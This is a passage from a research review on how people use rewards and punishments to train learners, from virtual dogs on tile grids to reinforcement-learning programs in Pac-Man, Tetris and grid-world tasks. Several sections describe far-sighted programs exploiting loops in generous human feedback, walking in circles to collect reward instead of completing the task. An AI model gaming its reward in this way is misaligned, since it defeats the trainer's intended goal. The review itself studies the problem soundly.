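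When people succeeded, they took 17 to 19 steps on average, whichever learner they had. A computed optimal teacher always succeeded and took 11 steps on average. Chuang and colleagues proved that this optimum is the same for every learner in the study. They concluded that the differences in human performance came solely from a mismatch between the learner people imagined and the one they got. People did best with γ = 0, so they apparently imagined a short-sighted learner. Earlier work on programs trained by human reward, including Knox and Stone (2014), also found that low discount factors suited human trainers.

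### Rewarding the wrong step and taking it back

The dog's starting position makes this a peculiar test of communication, because a teacher who gives honest feedback would usually fail it. Suppose she praises every step to the right and scolds every step to the left. The dog soon learns to go through the door, then returns to the same tile and goes through again. It will see the far end of the row only if it happens to wander there early or a squirrel leads it there, so she would succeed with about a quarter of her dogs.

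To do better, the trainer has to lead the dog away from the door, then turn it around and undo what she just taught it on each tile. Stepping left is never part of the target policy, so her early rewards mislead the dog if it interprets them as signals of what she wants. Her success then depends on how easily the dog unlearns what she taught it earlier.

A Q-learner updates the value of a step like this:

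new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (feedback + γ × best value on the next tile)

Here α is the learning rate, which Chuang and colleagues set to 0.9, as in Experiment 3. Old feedback therefore soon has little effect on the Q-learner, whereas the signaling learner retains all of it. In this version, a treat multiplies the odds that a step is correct by e (about 2.7), and a shock divides them by e.

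Suppose a teacher gives three treats for stepping left from a certain tile and then changes her mind. The dog has never tried stepping right from there, so the Q-learners give that step a value of 0. They switch to stepping right as soon as the value of stepping left falls below 0, and the signaling learner switches when the probability it assigns to stepping left falls below 50%.

| Feedback so far for stepping left | Q-learner, γ = 0, α = 0.9 | Q-learner, γ = 0, α = 0.1 | Signaling learner: probability that left is correct |
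|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Three treats | 1.00 | 0.27 | 95% |
| Then one shock | −0.80 | 0.14 | 88% |
| Then two shocks | −0.98 | 0.03 | 73% |
| Then three shocks | −1.00 | −0.07 | 50% |

One shock is enough to reverse the first dog's preference, while the signaling learner needs three just to become indifferent. The signaling learner is slow to change because the old treats still count in full. Chuang and colleagues recognize this problem but attribute it to the learner's growing certainty, which they say makes later feedback count for less. In fact, every shock changes the learner's odds by the same factor.

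If a teacher never changes her feedback for a given step, the signaling learner and the Q-learner with γ = 0 behave identically on this row. Both learn the same plan from praise for steps right and scolding for steps left. So, apart from chance, the gap between 35% and 56% must come from teachers who changed or mixed their feedback for the same step. The gap reflects how fast old feedback loses its influence on each learner, and is weak evidence about whether people were thinking of messages or of short-sighted incentives.

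### Whether the learning rate matters

The table also contradicts a remark in the paper. Chuang and colleagues say they varied γ but not the learning rate because the learning rate doesn't affect teaching. They prove this for the signaling learner, where changing the rate scales all the evidence proportionally, which leaves the ranking of the steps unchanged. They say something similar holds for Q-learning, but it doesn't hold for a given sequence of feedback. After three treats and a shock, a Q-learner with α = 0.9 plans to go right, while one with α = 0.1 still plans to go left. Only the optimal teacher's average of 11 steps stays the same.

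Their own preprint, first posted in 2020, contains evidence that the learning rate matters for human teachers. It describes a larger experiment with 749 participants. Five of its groups add up to the 305 people in the 2021 paper, so the two evidently share data. The preprint also tests a learner that averages all the feedback a step has received. As Chuang and colleagues point out, this is a Q-learner with γ = 0 whose learning rate shrinks with each visit. People succeeded with only about 26% of these dogs, against 47% to 51% of the dogs that also had γ = 0 but kept α fixed at 0.9, and so largely forgot earlier feedback. (All the preprint's rates are a little lower than the 2021 paper's because it leaves out dogs that learned in fewer than 11 steps.) The preprint's abstract credits a small discount factor together with a large learning rate, while the 2021 paper credits only the discount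 factor.

The proof about the optimal teacher doesn't support the stronger conclusion. It allows rewards of any size, whereas the slider only ran from −1 to 1. A perfect teacher could probably work within that limit by luring the dog left with tiny rewards that are easy to cancel. Someone who lures it with treats instead will need several shocks to retrain a signaling learner, but only one to retrain a forgetful learner. So two learners can be equally easy for a perfect teacher to train even if one is harder for an ordinary teacher.

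### What the four-tile experiment changes

The comparison among the four main Q-learners is sounder, since they shared a learning rate and differed only in γ. Dogs that put more weight on future rewards (a higher γ) were harder to train, and the update rule shows why. Suppose a teacher has lured a dog with γ = 0.9 to the far left end with one treat per step. She gives it another treat for its first step back to the right. On the next tile it still plans to go left, and she shocks it when it does. The value of the step left falls only from 0.90 to 0.51, because it leads to a tile where the dog expects a treat for turning round. If she keeps giving the treat and the shock, she needs five shocks to change the dog's plan, while a dog with γ = 0 needs one. If she only scolds it for going left, going back and forth has a positive value, and the dog can keep moving between the two tiles.

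The 2021 result agrees with Ho and colleagues' main negative finding, that people do not teach as if learners patiently maximize reward, but it undermines a different step in their argument. In Experiment 3, people succeeded in training signal readers and failed with patient reward maximizers, which Ho and colleagues took as evidence that people use rewards to communicate. But none of the learners in that experiment was described as short-sighted, and a short-sighted learner (γ = 0) might have done as well as the signal readers. On the nine-tile grid, a teacher never has to reward a wrong step and later reverse that feedback, so the signal reader's long memory would do little harm. It might even help, because one careless shock can overturn everything a forgetful dog has learned about a step.

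Comparing success rates may never settle the question for learners this simple. The preprint shows that the signaling learner makes the same choices as a short-sighted learner that adds up all the rewards each step has earned, so "left is probably correct" and "left has earned high rewards so far" describe the same calculation. The hypotheses predict different choices only if the learner does something that a running total can't, such as applying praise for one path tile to the others or taking into account what the teacher thinks the learner already knows.

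Chuang and colleagues are cautious about generalizing, and note that their task and participants differed from those in the 2019 experiments. Their instructions also favored the incentive view by explaining the arrows on the brain scanner as what the dog "likes" and "dislikes", so participants learned from the start that feedback changes a dog's tastes. Participants in the 2019 experiments received no such explanation.

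### Teachers who don't see the loop coming

A teacher could also be trying to motivate a patient dog and overlook the loop. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that if a learner will maximize her feedback, she has to make sure it contains no unexpected way to earn reward. That is hard to do while moving a slider. Ho and colleagues call these loops a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning. The experts who wrote faulty rewards for learning programs made this mistake by judging each action separately.

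Some of the data are hard to explain this way. It takes effort to work out that a dog can gain reward by walking a four-tile circuit, but it is easy to see that a dog rewarded for stepping up and for stepping back down can keep doing both. In Experiment 1b, 55 of 80 people nevertheless produced a loop on the path alone. A teacher can also avoid loops without foreseeing them by rewarding only the finished job, which is a familiar kind of incentive. Ho and colleagues counted only one person in Experiment 1a whose feedback resembled that of a teacher designing incentives. This argument isn't conclusive, since a trainer might reward early steps just to get an inexperienced dog moving.

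The better reply comes from Experiment 3, where people could watch the loops happen and still did not cut rewards more for reward maximizers than for signal readers. The strength of this reply depends on whether they understood what they saw. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people videos of simulated robots learning to clean a room and to push a box, and collected 816 written answers about what the robots were doing and why. In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) re-examined these answers and found that observers often mistook exploration for random behavior or a failure to learn. One wrote, "The robot is not learning here at all." Observers also underestimated how long learning takes and overlooked gradual improvement.

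These studies support the earlier suggestion that teachers mistook a circling dog for one that hadn't understood. The comparison is loose because the people in them only watched, and the robots were still learning, whereas a circling dog has already learned how to earn rewards. Still, the loops plausibly persisted in part because teachers overlooked them. If people often miss loops in front of them, the loops they produced in Experiment 1 are weaker evidence of what they intended.

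### Dogs that want to go home

Participants may have assumed that the dog had its own reasons to go inside. Ho and colleagues leave such motives to future work, but a dog owner could reasonably think that dogs like being at home. In that case, the biscuits along the path would only add to the dog's existing motivation.

In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, a dog standing beside the house can earn about 2.09 by circling or 1 by taking its treat. It will go in if being home is worth at least another 1.09 to it, slightly more than a treat, which is plausible. A dog that earns praise for every step along the path, in either direction, can earn 5 by pacing, so being home would have to be worth at least another four treats. The explanation therefore works better for the participants who marked correct actions than for the state trainers.

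People readily credit artificial learners with goals. In interviews with nine people that preceded the study of 34, Hilpert and colleagues found that observers thought a simulated agent had aims that were not part of its reward, such as reaching the exit "as safely as possible".

Experiment 3c comes closest to testing this explanation, although Ho and colleagues designed it for another purpose. Few people would assume that Alex, a muddy four-year-old, is eager to reach the bathroom. Yet the results resembled those for dogs, and rewards for intermediate steps were, if anything, slightly higher. In all three parts of Experiment 3, a learner that kept turning away from the goal also gave its teacher evidence that it had little desire to get there. A teacher who had been relying on that desire should then have rewarded the last step more, relative to earlier steps.

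Participants might instead have assumed that the learner wanted to do whatever the teacher wanted. The signaling hypothesis already includes this assumption, so this explanation is not an alternative to communication.

### Being told to keep the dog on the path

The instructions in Experiment 1a asked for dogs that would enter the house "by staying along the path and staying out of the garden". A dog enters the house only once but can stay on the path at every step, so a conscientious participant might reward every step that complies. On this reading, people were using rewards as reinforcement, and staying on the path was part of what they reinforced. In Experiment 3 they largely succeeded in training the dogs to stay on the path.

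This explains state training better than either original hypothesis does. It doesn't explain the other large group in Experiment 1a, the 15 people who punished the dog for walking backward along the path. The dog was obeying the instructions about the path and the garden, so these participants must have been judging each step by whether it led to the house. Their feedback still contained the loop through the garden.

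None of the 2019 experiments varied the wording of the instructions, though Experiment 3c changed the story while keeping its structure. A different instruction may well produce different feedback. When MacGlashan and colleagues asked for the fastest permitted route, people who had already watched the dog take a permitted detour typically scolded it for starting the detour again. That experiment also differed in other ways, so we can't tell from it how much the wording contributed.

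### Rewards that motivate and inform

All these explanations, like the original two, assume that a teacher has only one purpose. Ho and colleagues concede that the two uses can mix. They say their experiments rule out only the use of feedback purely as reinforcement, which is a weaker claim than the "not reinforcements" in their article's title.

Research on learners makes a mixture of reinforcement and communication plausible. Ho and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which praise and signs of a good reputation activated areas that also respond to food, water and money. They also discuss work by Edward Deci, Richard Ryan and others on how rewards affect people's interest in an activity. People tend to lose interest when they see a reward as an attempt to control them, but to become more interested when they take the same reward as information about how well they are doing. A teacher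 may not have a single interpretation in mind when she gives a reward.

The best evidence against an even mixture of motivating and informing is that people in Experiment 1b produced loops about equally often with physical rewards and with words, so they didn't seem to adjust the proportions. But a mixture that stays the same whatever the reward is hard to tell from a single purpose, and the idea fits almost any result unless someone specifies how much of each use to expect. An experimenter could measure the two uses separately by comparing how people teach a dog that knows the way but dawdles and one that is eager but lost. A teacher who wants to motivate should reward the first dog more generously, while a teacher who wants to inform should give the second more feedback. The 2019 experiments did not include this comparison.

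## Experiments with other tasks and other instructions

Most of the evidence so far comes from learners walking across a few tiles, where the teacher can see the correct route and has little to do except rate each step. Other experiments, several of them by members of the original group, changed the task, the ways people could teach, or the instructions.

### Guiding a search with praise and criticism

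Sarin and Cushman built an experiment much like the game of "hot or cold". A learner had to find one object among 64. Each object had six features (shape, color, pattern, tone, boundary and center), each with two settings, such as red or purple. The target was worth 100 points and every other object 1 point. The 243 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, knew the target and had to earn as many points as possible. They could only rate the learner's choices, from "very bad" to "very good".

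The learner was in fact a script, and its first three choices were the same for everyone. The first object had nothing in common with the target, the second matched it in shape, and the third matched it in shape and color. The fourth object always matched on two features, but participants saw one of three versions:

| Matches on the fourth choice | Had the learner matched them before? | Mean rating (−2 to 2) |
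|---|---|---|
| Shape and pattern | Shape twice | −0.27 |
| Color and pattern | Color once | −0.93 |
| Tone and pattern | Neither | −1.32 |

A teacher who passed on the points each object earned, or who counted matching features, would have rated the three choices equally. A teacher trying to convey as much new information as possible would have been kindest to the learner that had just found two new features, but participants were harshest to that learner. Sarin and Cushman conclude that teachers first try to establish common ground, meaning features that both sides already know to be right, and criticize a learner for abandoning them. They call feedback communicatively structured when the teacher chooses it for its effect on the learner's beliefs, so that it depends on the learner's earlier choices as well as the current one.

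The teacher may have been so cautious because they couldn't know how the learner would understand "very bad". The learner's first choice had all six features wrong, and each feature has only two settings. A learner who took "very bad" to mean "all six features are wrong" could therefore have reversed them all and found the target on its second try. But "very bad" could also just mean "not this one".

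The ratings have a simpler explanation, though. All three versions of the learner got the pattern right on the fourth choice, so they differed only in whether the other match was shape, color or tone. People who find shape the most noticeable feature and tone the least would produce the same order even if they ignored the learner's history. Sarin and Cushman acknowledge that shape and color may be easier to communicate about. Repeating the experiment with the features in different roles would show whether this matters. The learner that matched on tone and pattern had also changed four features at once, while the others had changed two, so it may have looked as if it was guessing.

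The experiment can't show whether people use praise as an incentive or as a message. The learner's choice on one trial doesn't affect what it can choose on the next, so there are no loops to exploit, and Sarin and Cushman started from the communicative view. A trainer who used praise as an incentive would also stop praising a learner that slipped back. If the features don't explain the result, it supports MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that people judge an action partly by what the learner has done before. It also shows a limit of the basic action-signaling model, which divides actions into right and wrong. Only the target was right, yet the average rating improved as soon as the learner matched a single feature.

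### When teachers can do more than reward

Dog owners also pick their dogs up and move them. In *Teaching by Intervention*, Ho, Littman and Austerweil had 35 people on Mechanical Turk teach a virtual dog only in this way. The dog started at the bottom of a seven-by-four grid and had to reach its own bowl in the upper right corner without crossing two lawns or eating from the neighbor's bowl in the upper left. After any step, the participant could click on the dog and drop it on any tile. As in Experiment 2, the dog followed a script and improved regardless of what the participant did, from entirely random steps on day 1 to perfect behavior by the end of the 12 days.

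The researchers compared three teaching strategies. In *undoing*, the teacher puts the dog back where it was before its mistake. In *correcting*, the teacher puts the dog where the right step would have taken it. In *backward chaining*, the teacher starts the dog near the goal and moves the starting point farther from the goal as the dog learns.

Participants intervened after 66% of wrong steps and only 6% of right ones. On average, 59% of a person's interventions undid a step and 15% corrected it. The rest did neither, but people usually moved the dog only a short distance, which suggests that they seldom used backward chaining.

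This agrees with one finding from the reward experiments, that people mostly dealt with one step at a time and did not plan the lesson around the whole route.

Teachers' use of undoing doesn't help much to show whether they meant their feedback as an incentive or a message, because undoing can work as either. If a dog that maximizes reward treats being put back as the result of its step, the step delays its meal. With the discount factor of 0.95 that the researchers used in simulations, one wasted step makes the meal worth 5% less. A dog that reads feedback as a signal would conclude that the step was wrong. One might expect a teacher who mainly wanted to inform the dog to correct it more often, because correcting shows which step was right, while undoing only rules one out and can leave up to three others.

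In the simulations, undoing was also a good way to teach a reward maximizer if the teacher caught nearly every mistake. It worked better than correcting, partly because a corrected dog makes progress without taking the right step itself. When the teacher intervened only as often as people did, undoing and backward chaining worked about equally well. People's strategy therefore suited a reward maximizer reasonably well, but they didn't use it often enough, a less serious failure than rewarding a dog for walking in circles.

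Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) removed the restrictions altogether in *Teaching is a Process*. They showed the same 34 people videos of robots learning to clean a room and push a box, and asked after each video how they would help the robot learn better. Evaluative feedback was only one of five kinds of help in the 204 answers. People also wanted to give corrective advice, demonstrate the task, supply information such as a map, or deliberately hold back. Some proposed adding sensors to the robot or removing vases from the room.

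These participants had read a short introduction to reinforcement learning and a description of how the robots earned rewards. Some still wanted to "let the robot know" where things were, which would only help a learner that could understand such facts. This fits the idea that people treat a learner as someone to inform. But the participants never taught a robot, and they were answering an open question about helping, to which people might offer any kind of suggestion.

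In their answers, some people judged the robot's progress against its earlier performance ("the robots aim has improved a lot") and others against what the task required ("it fails to even touch the box"). The people in MacGlashan and colleagues' detour experiment also seemed to use both standards.

### What silence means

The basic action-signaling learner learns nothing from a teacher's silence, but teachers may mean something by it. If silence meant "carry on", a teacher could stop rewarding intermediate steps and still guide a dog home, and the loops would lose most of their value.

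Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tested what happens when the instructions give silence a meaning. They had 26 campus volunteers watch videos of Pac-Man, a game in which a character eats pellets in a maze while avoiding a ghost. After each move, the volunteers could press one key for "correct action", press another for "bad action", or stay silent by pressing neither. At first, the researchers told them nothing about silence, and the volunteers were silent about 30% of the time.

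The researchers then told 13 of the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had not made a mistake, and the other 13 that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Everyone rated the earlier videos again, mirrored so that they looked new but showed the same moves.

To measure how useful the ratings were, the researchers gave them to a program that was also learning from the game's own score. The program treated each key press as evidence about whether a move was good, much as the action-signaling learner does. Each "correct" rating multiplied the odds that the move was good by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The table shows the program's average score over its first 1,000 games on two boards.

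| Source of the ratings | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, silence not explained | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

The instruction that silence meant approval reduced the benefit of having a human teacher by about 40% on board 2 and about 70% on board 3. The opposite instruction made little difference. Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people may already tend to use silence to show approval, and that telling them what it means only makes the results worse.

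The instructions changed more than the meaning of silence, though. The approval group was told to press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better, and "correct" only when they were sure it had made the best move. Volunteers who followed these instructions would have criticized many acceptable moves and said nothing about many good ones. If the program ignored silence in this comparison, as seems likely, it would have missed much of that group's approval. The reported margins of error are also too narrow for conclusions about people in general, because they come from running the program many times on ratings from only 13 volunteers per group.

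Cederborg and colleagues also varied how the program interpreted silence. It did better when it counted silence as approval, even with ratings from people who had been told that silence meant disapproval. This was partly because the moves in the videos were fairly good. A program told that every move was good also did better than one told that every move was bad, so the result is weak evidence about what the volunteers meant by silence.

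An incidental finding was that people's ratings were more useful than the simulated teacher's. The simulated teacher had a single winning policy and criticized any move that departed from it, while people approved of several ways to win. Like the simulated teacher, the basic action-signaling learner assumes that the target policy has one right action for each situation. A better model of human feedback might allow for teachers who consider several actions acceptable in the same situation.

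The volunteers could not have created a trap like the one in the garden, because the program did not choose its actions to earn their approval. Nobody seems to have tried the silence instructions on the dog task. Doing so would show whether people stop rewarding intermediate steps once they have another way to say "carry on".

### Teachers who know that the learner wants rewards

A more direct test would be to tell teachers that the dog is trying to collect as many treats as possible, which the participants in Experiment 3 did not know. If the teachers still rewarded every step along the path, a wrong guess about the dog would be an unlikely explanation. If they saved the treats for the door, it would suggest that people use rewards as messages or incentives depending on the learner.

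This test and two related ones appear not to have been run. Researchers could teach people to recognize loops before training begins. They could also make rewards scarce, for instance by giving each teacher a limited supply of biscuits. Someone using biscuits as incentives should save some for the last step, while someone using them as messages should give them where the dog is unsure of the way.

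The closest evidence comes from people who write rewards for learning programs in advance. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to do this for a simulated creature on a four-by-four grid. The creature had to spend as much time as possible free of hunger, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The experts assigned a reward to each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not, and chose the learning program and its settings. They had to be careful about rewarding the creature for drinking, because if being hungry but not thirsty earns at least as much as being fed, the creature's best plan is to stay by the water and keep drinking.

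Although the experts knew the program would maximize reward, 53% of them wrote rewards that specified the wrong task. Telling dog trainers that the dog maximizes reward might therefore not be enough to remove the loops. But the experts had to set all their rewards before the program started learning, whereas a dog trainer can respond to each step.

Non-experts may do better than this suggests. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked people without AI expertise to specify a behavior either as a goal or as a set of rewards. Participants were about equally accurate with both, though they strongly preferred goals. However, the study's definition of a correct specification is lenient, since the intended behavior only has to be among the best available under the rewards. A teacher who gave no rewards would pass, because every behavior would then be equally good, though the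 paper classifies such cases separately as underspecified. The teacher of a patient dog has to make the intended route better than every alternative.

In three studies, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to train people to give the kind of feedback a program expects. The participants' preferences were used to train AI systems. The researchers showed participants quantities calculated from the model of human preferences that the training method assumed, taught them that model, or changed the wording of the question. All three could be adapted to the dog task, for instance by showing teachers the total reward a dog would earn by circling.

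### Punishments that do no harm

Researchers can also study what people expect from feedback by asking them how well it will work. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) report four such experiments in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, which are summarized in *Punishment*. People expected harmless but communicative punishments to work as well as harmful ones. They also readily looked for the message in a punishment, and expected the offender to learn more when that message was easier to work out.

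An advantage of this evidence is that it does not depend on loops, discount factors or the layout of a garden. If people thought of punishment purely as a material loss, they should have expected the harmless version to be less effective. But a harmless punishment, such as a public rebuke, can still be unpleasant enough to work as an incentive, even though it takes nothing from the offender.

Mott and Solomon (2025) separated the message from the punishment more cleanly. They distinguished punishments directed at the person from punishments directed at the action. In one study, the recipient of one type mistakenly believed they had received the other. Participants' predictions of the recipient's future behavior depended on the punishment the recipient believed they had received, not the actual one. Participants' judgments about what the recipient had learned statistically accounted for this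 effect. A theory based only on the actual punishment would not predict this result.

These experiments are about people, who can be expected to understand a message, so they can't show that anyone expects a dog to understand one. They are also about punishment, whereas the loops in the garden come mainly from generous rewards.

Punishment can also fail to communicate what the punisher intends. In online experiments, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025, *What people learn from punishment*) found that observers can reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same punishment. Some learn that the act was wrong, while others lose respect for the authority that punished it. The action-signaling learner never has the second reaction, because it assumes that the teacher's target policy is the one to follow.

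### Who the teachers were

Most of the teachers in these studies were adults recruited through online panels. The main exceptions, the Pac-Man volunteers and the reinforcement learning experts, did different tasks, so their results don't show whether the loops would appear in other groups. In the intervention study, Ho and colleagues asked participants about their dog-training experience but did not report whether it affected how they taught.

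Experienced animal trainers would be especially informative to study because they have practice withdrawing rewards as an animal improves. If they also produced loops while a dog was still learning, inexperience would be a less likely explanation for them. Children would also be informative because they have had less time to pick up ideas about how rewards are supposed to work. The experiments described here do not show how either group would teach.

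| What varied | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task: find one object among 64 | Sarin and Cushman | Equally close choices received different ratings, perhaps because of the learner's history |
| Task: four tiles and a door | Chuang and colleagues | People did best with short-sighted learners |
| Means of teaching: moving the dog | Ho and colleagues | People mostly undid single steps |
| Learner: a child instead of a dog | Experiment 3c | Similar rewards and similar failures |
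| Labels: physical or verbal | Experiment 1b | Loops about equally common |
| Instructions: the meaning of silence | Cederborg and colleagues | "Silence means approval" made ratings less useful; the opposite made little difference |
| Population: experts writing rewards for a program | Booth and colleagues | 53% specified the wrong task |
| Instructions: the learner maximizes reward | Apparently none | Unknown |
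| Cost: a limited supply of rewards | Apparently none | Unknown |

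## What people do when they train working learning programs

Computer scientists had been letting people train programs with rewards and punishments for more than a decade before the dog experiments. The researchers mainly wanted programs that learned well, so they tried different interpretations of feedback and kept the ones that worked. Their studies show how people train a program that actually learns from them, but are weaker evidence of what people mean by their feedback, because a program can learn well using an interpretation that its trainer never had in mind.

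### Fading, early and generous feedback

Cobot, which Charles Isbell and colleagues described in 2001, was a program that took part in conversations in a text-only online world. Users could type commands to reward or punish it, and it learned when to do things such as proposing a topic. MacGlashan and colleagues note that the project ran into difficulties because users gave less feedback over time. When feedback drops, a program that only counts rewards can't distinguish satisfied users from those who have lost interest.

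Trainers may also adjust their signals to what they think a program can use. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) had 561 museum visitors, aged 6 to 72, train a program to play a Mario game. They told some visitors that the program would also learn from their facial expressions, though it used only their key presses. Those visitors tended to exaggerate their expressions, which made it easier for a model to predict from their faces whether they were rewarding or punishing. People adjust their signals for the recipient in this way when they communicate, but here the instruction more or less asked them to.

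In 2008, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal published a study of people training a simulated robot in a kitchen. The robot added the trainers' rewards to a reward from the task. Trainers used rewards both to judge the robot's last action and to steer its next one, and the robot did better when they could also give it advice. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani also report in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (2020) that teachers want to guide future actions.

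A reward that arrives before an action can't reinforce it. A learner that treats the reward as reinforcement will instead credit whatever it did just beforehand. The reward makes more sense as a message meaning "do that next", so advance rewards are some of the better evidence from working programs that people use rewards to communicate. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an advance reward can also be an incentive, as when an owner holds out a biscuit to lure a dog.

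Trainers also gave mostly positive feedback (69.8% over the whole study). Even in the first quarter of training, when the kitchen robot usually performed worst, 16 of 18 trainers gave more rewards than punishments. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone looked at 46 people who had trained programs to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a steep hill. Forty-five had given more positive feedback than negative, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose programs couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more positive feedback than negative.

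If those eight had only been marking each move right or wrong, they would probably have criticized more. Perhaps they were encouraging the program or praising small improvements. Either way, their generous feedback lets a program gain net reward by walking in circles.

### Programs that look ahead

Designers had been making human-trained programs discount future rewards heavily, without commenting on it. When researchers write the rewards themselves, they rarely set the discount factor γ below 0.9, but Cobot used 0.7 and the kitchen robot 0.75. One project used 0.99, but its program acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only about 13% of its value. TAMER, Knox and Stone's own program, used 0.

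To test the effect of longer foresight, Knox and Stone took the feedback of 19 people who had trained TAMER to drive the car and fitted a model of each person's rewards. Another program then learned to maximize the modeled rewards, using 15 values of γ. With γ = 1, the car failed to reach the top within its 400 steps, the worst possible result, under all 19 models. With γ = 0.99, it failed under 18 of them. The program generally collected more reward as its driving got worse, and in the five cases Knox and Stone watched, it was going round in circles. But these trainers had only seen a short-sighted program, so they had no chance to notice a loop and correct it.

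In a second experiment, 42 participants recruited on Mechanical Turk trained a simulated robot to find water as fast as possible on a grid of 30 tiles. They could press one key to reward it and another to punish it whenever they liked. The robot's discount factor, γ, was 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. It revised its plan about 40 times per step, so it exploited any change in the rewards almost immediately.

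Success fell steadily as γ rose. Robots with γ = 0 were significantly more likely to reach the water all five times than robots with γ = 0.9 or γ = 1, although each group had only 7 to 10 trainers. Of the 42 trainers, 35 (83%) gave rewards containing a loop that would trap a robot with γ = 1. In the first dog experiments, 92% and 89% of participants produced loops, so the tendency to produce them doesn't depend on dogs, sliders or learners that ignore their teachers.

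The trainers reacted to their robot's behavior. The more the robot looked ahead, the lower their ratio of reward to punishment, and with γ at 0.99 or above, most of them punished more than they rewarded. One trainer of a robot with γ = 0.9 wrote that only the punishment key worked. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Experiment 3, where people gave reward maximizers and signal readers similar rewards for intermediate steps. A robot that wanders makes more mistakes for its trainer to punish, so the ratio can fall even if the trainer's response to each particular step stays the same. Half of the trainers who mostly punished still produced a loop.

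These results, like those of the four-tile experiment, don't show whether trainers have a short-sighted learner in mind or are judging actions. Knox and Stone allowed for this, writing that if γ = 0 turned out to be ideal, the term "human reward" might have to be replaced by one that doesn't suggest the rewards of reinforcement learning.

### When the goal doesn't end the rewards

Short-sighted programs avoid loops, but a trainer has to teach them what to do at every step. Knox and Stone (2014) found another solution in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. They returned the robot to the start each time it reached the water and let it treat rewards from later rounds as consequences of its actions in the current round. Reaching the water then led to more rewards instead of ending them.

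Fido shows why this helps. Suppose someone puts him straight back on the start tile whenever he enters the house. With γ = 0.9 and the rewards from the earlier worked example, going home again and again is worth 6.06 to him, compared with 2.88 for circling. He would go home even if his owner rewarded every step onto the path, since pacing up and down would earn him only 5. (These figures, like the other worked examples in this section, are new calculations.)

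Knox and Stone tested the idea with 107 trainers. Robots with γ = 0.99 now had the highest rate of complete success, though they were not significantly better than the more short-sighted ones. The differences appeared when the researchers tested what the successful robots had learned. They first started each robot from ten tiles off its usual route. With γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 robots found the water from every one of them, and robots with lower values of γ did so less often. The researchers then blocked the route just before the goal:

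| Discount factor γ | Successful robots that found a way round |
|---|---|
| 0 or 0.7 | none |
| 0.9 | 1 of 14 |
| 0.99 | 9 of 19 |
| 1 | 1 of 12 |

Knox and Stone take this as support for the idea that a far-sighted program can learn the purpose of a task from human reward, as well as the steps. The result is more about the programs than their trainers. A trainer who only praises correct steps creates a path of rewarded tiles, and a program that plans ahead can gain reward by returning to that path from anywhere, even if the trainer never tried to tell it where the water was. The robots may also have had different amounts of experience with the tiles used in the first test.

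The same idea is relevant to the dog experiments. Ho and colleagues modeled a reward-maximizing dog that expects no more rewards after it enters the house, but participants in the longer experiments trained the same dog day after day. A teacher who thought the dog was looking forward to tomorrow's treats might not have worried that it would walk in loops to collect more today. This reasoning works only if entering the house sooner brings more lessons, and the number of days was fixed. But people who overlooked the loops could easily have overlooked that too.

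Continuing the task doesn't solve the problem for every program. On a large task, a program can't keep recalculating the value of every situation, so it concentrates on those near its current position. When Knox and Stone gave the robot this limitation, it took an average of 272 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93 without it. Praise raised the value of the familiar tiles, while the unexplored ones still had a value of zero, so the robot stayed where it had been praised.

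### What four algorithms take feedback to mean

Other researchers changed the program's interpretation of feedback altogether. TAMER stores an estimate H of the feedback it would get for each action a in each situation s. In its simplest form, it updates the estimate after receiving feedback f like this, where α is the learning rate:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × (f − H(s, a))

It then takes the action with the highest H, as the Q-learner with γ = 0 did in Chuang and colleagues' four-tile experiment, so the trainer has to consider each action's future consequences.

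Cederborg and colleagues' Pac-Man program used Advise, a form of *policy shaping* that Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013. It treats feedback as a "right" or "wrong" label that is accurate with probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, then

P(a is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.7, the value used in the Pac-Man experiment, three "right" labels give a 93% probability that the action is right. The action-signaling learner's response to praise corresponds to a C of about 0.73. Advise multiplies the probabilities from the labels by those from the program's own experience of the task.

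SABL, from Loftin and colleagues, adds the trainer's habits to the likelihood:

P(policy, given the history) ∝ P(policy) × P(each response, given the policy and the trainer's habits)

A trainer can respond with praise, criticism or silence. Suppose she praises 30% of right actions, criticizes 80% of wrong ones and otherwise does nothing. She is then silent after 70% of right actions and 20% of wrong ones, so her silence multiplies the odds that an action was right by 3.5. If she praised most right actions and ignored the wrong ones, silence would suggest that an action was wrong. SABL can learn these habits during training, so it could interpret the silence of a trainer who stops praising a dog that knows the way.

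COACH adjusts the program's behavior directly:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇ log π(s, a)

Here θ is the set of numbers that determine the program's habits, π(s, a) is how likely the program currently is to take the action, and ∇ log π(s, a) is the change in θ that would make the action more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction, criticism moves it in the opposite direction, and silence leaves it unchanged. MacGlashan and colleagues designed the rule for feedback that resembles an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's current behavior.

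However, COACH's success would not show that people give feedback of this kind, because, as the same paper points out, the rule works equally well if trainers report the full value of an action, or that value minus any amount that is the same for every action in the situation. A uniformly generous trainer would, on average, teach COACH the same thing as one who wasn't. This is useful to a designer, because the trainers Knox and Stone studied were generous.

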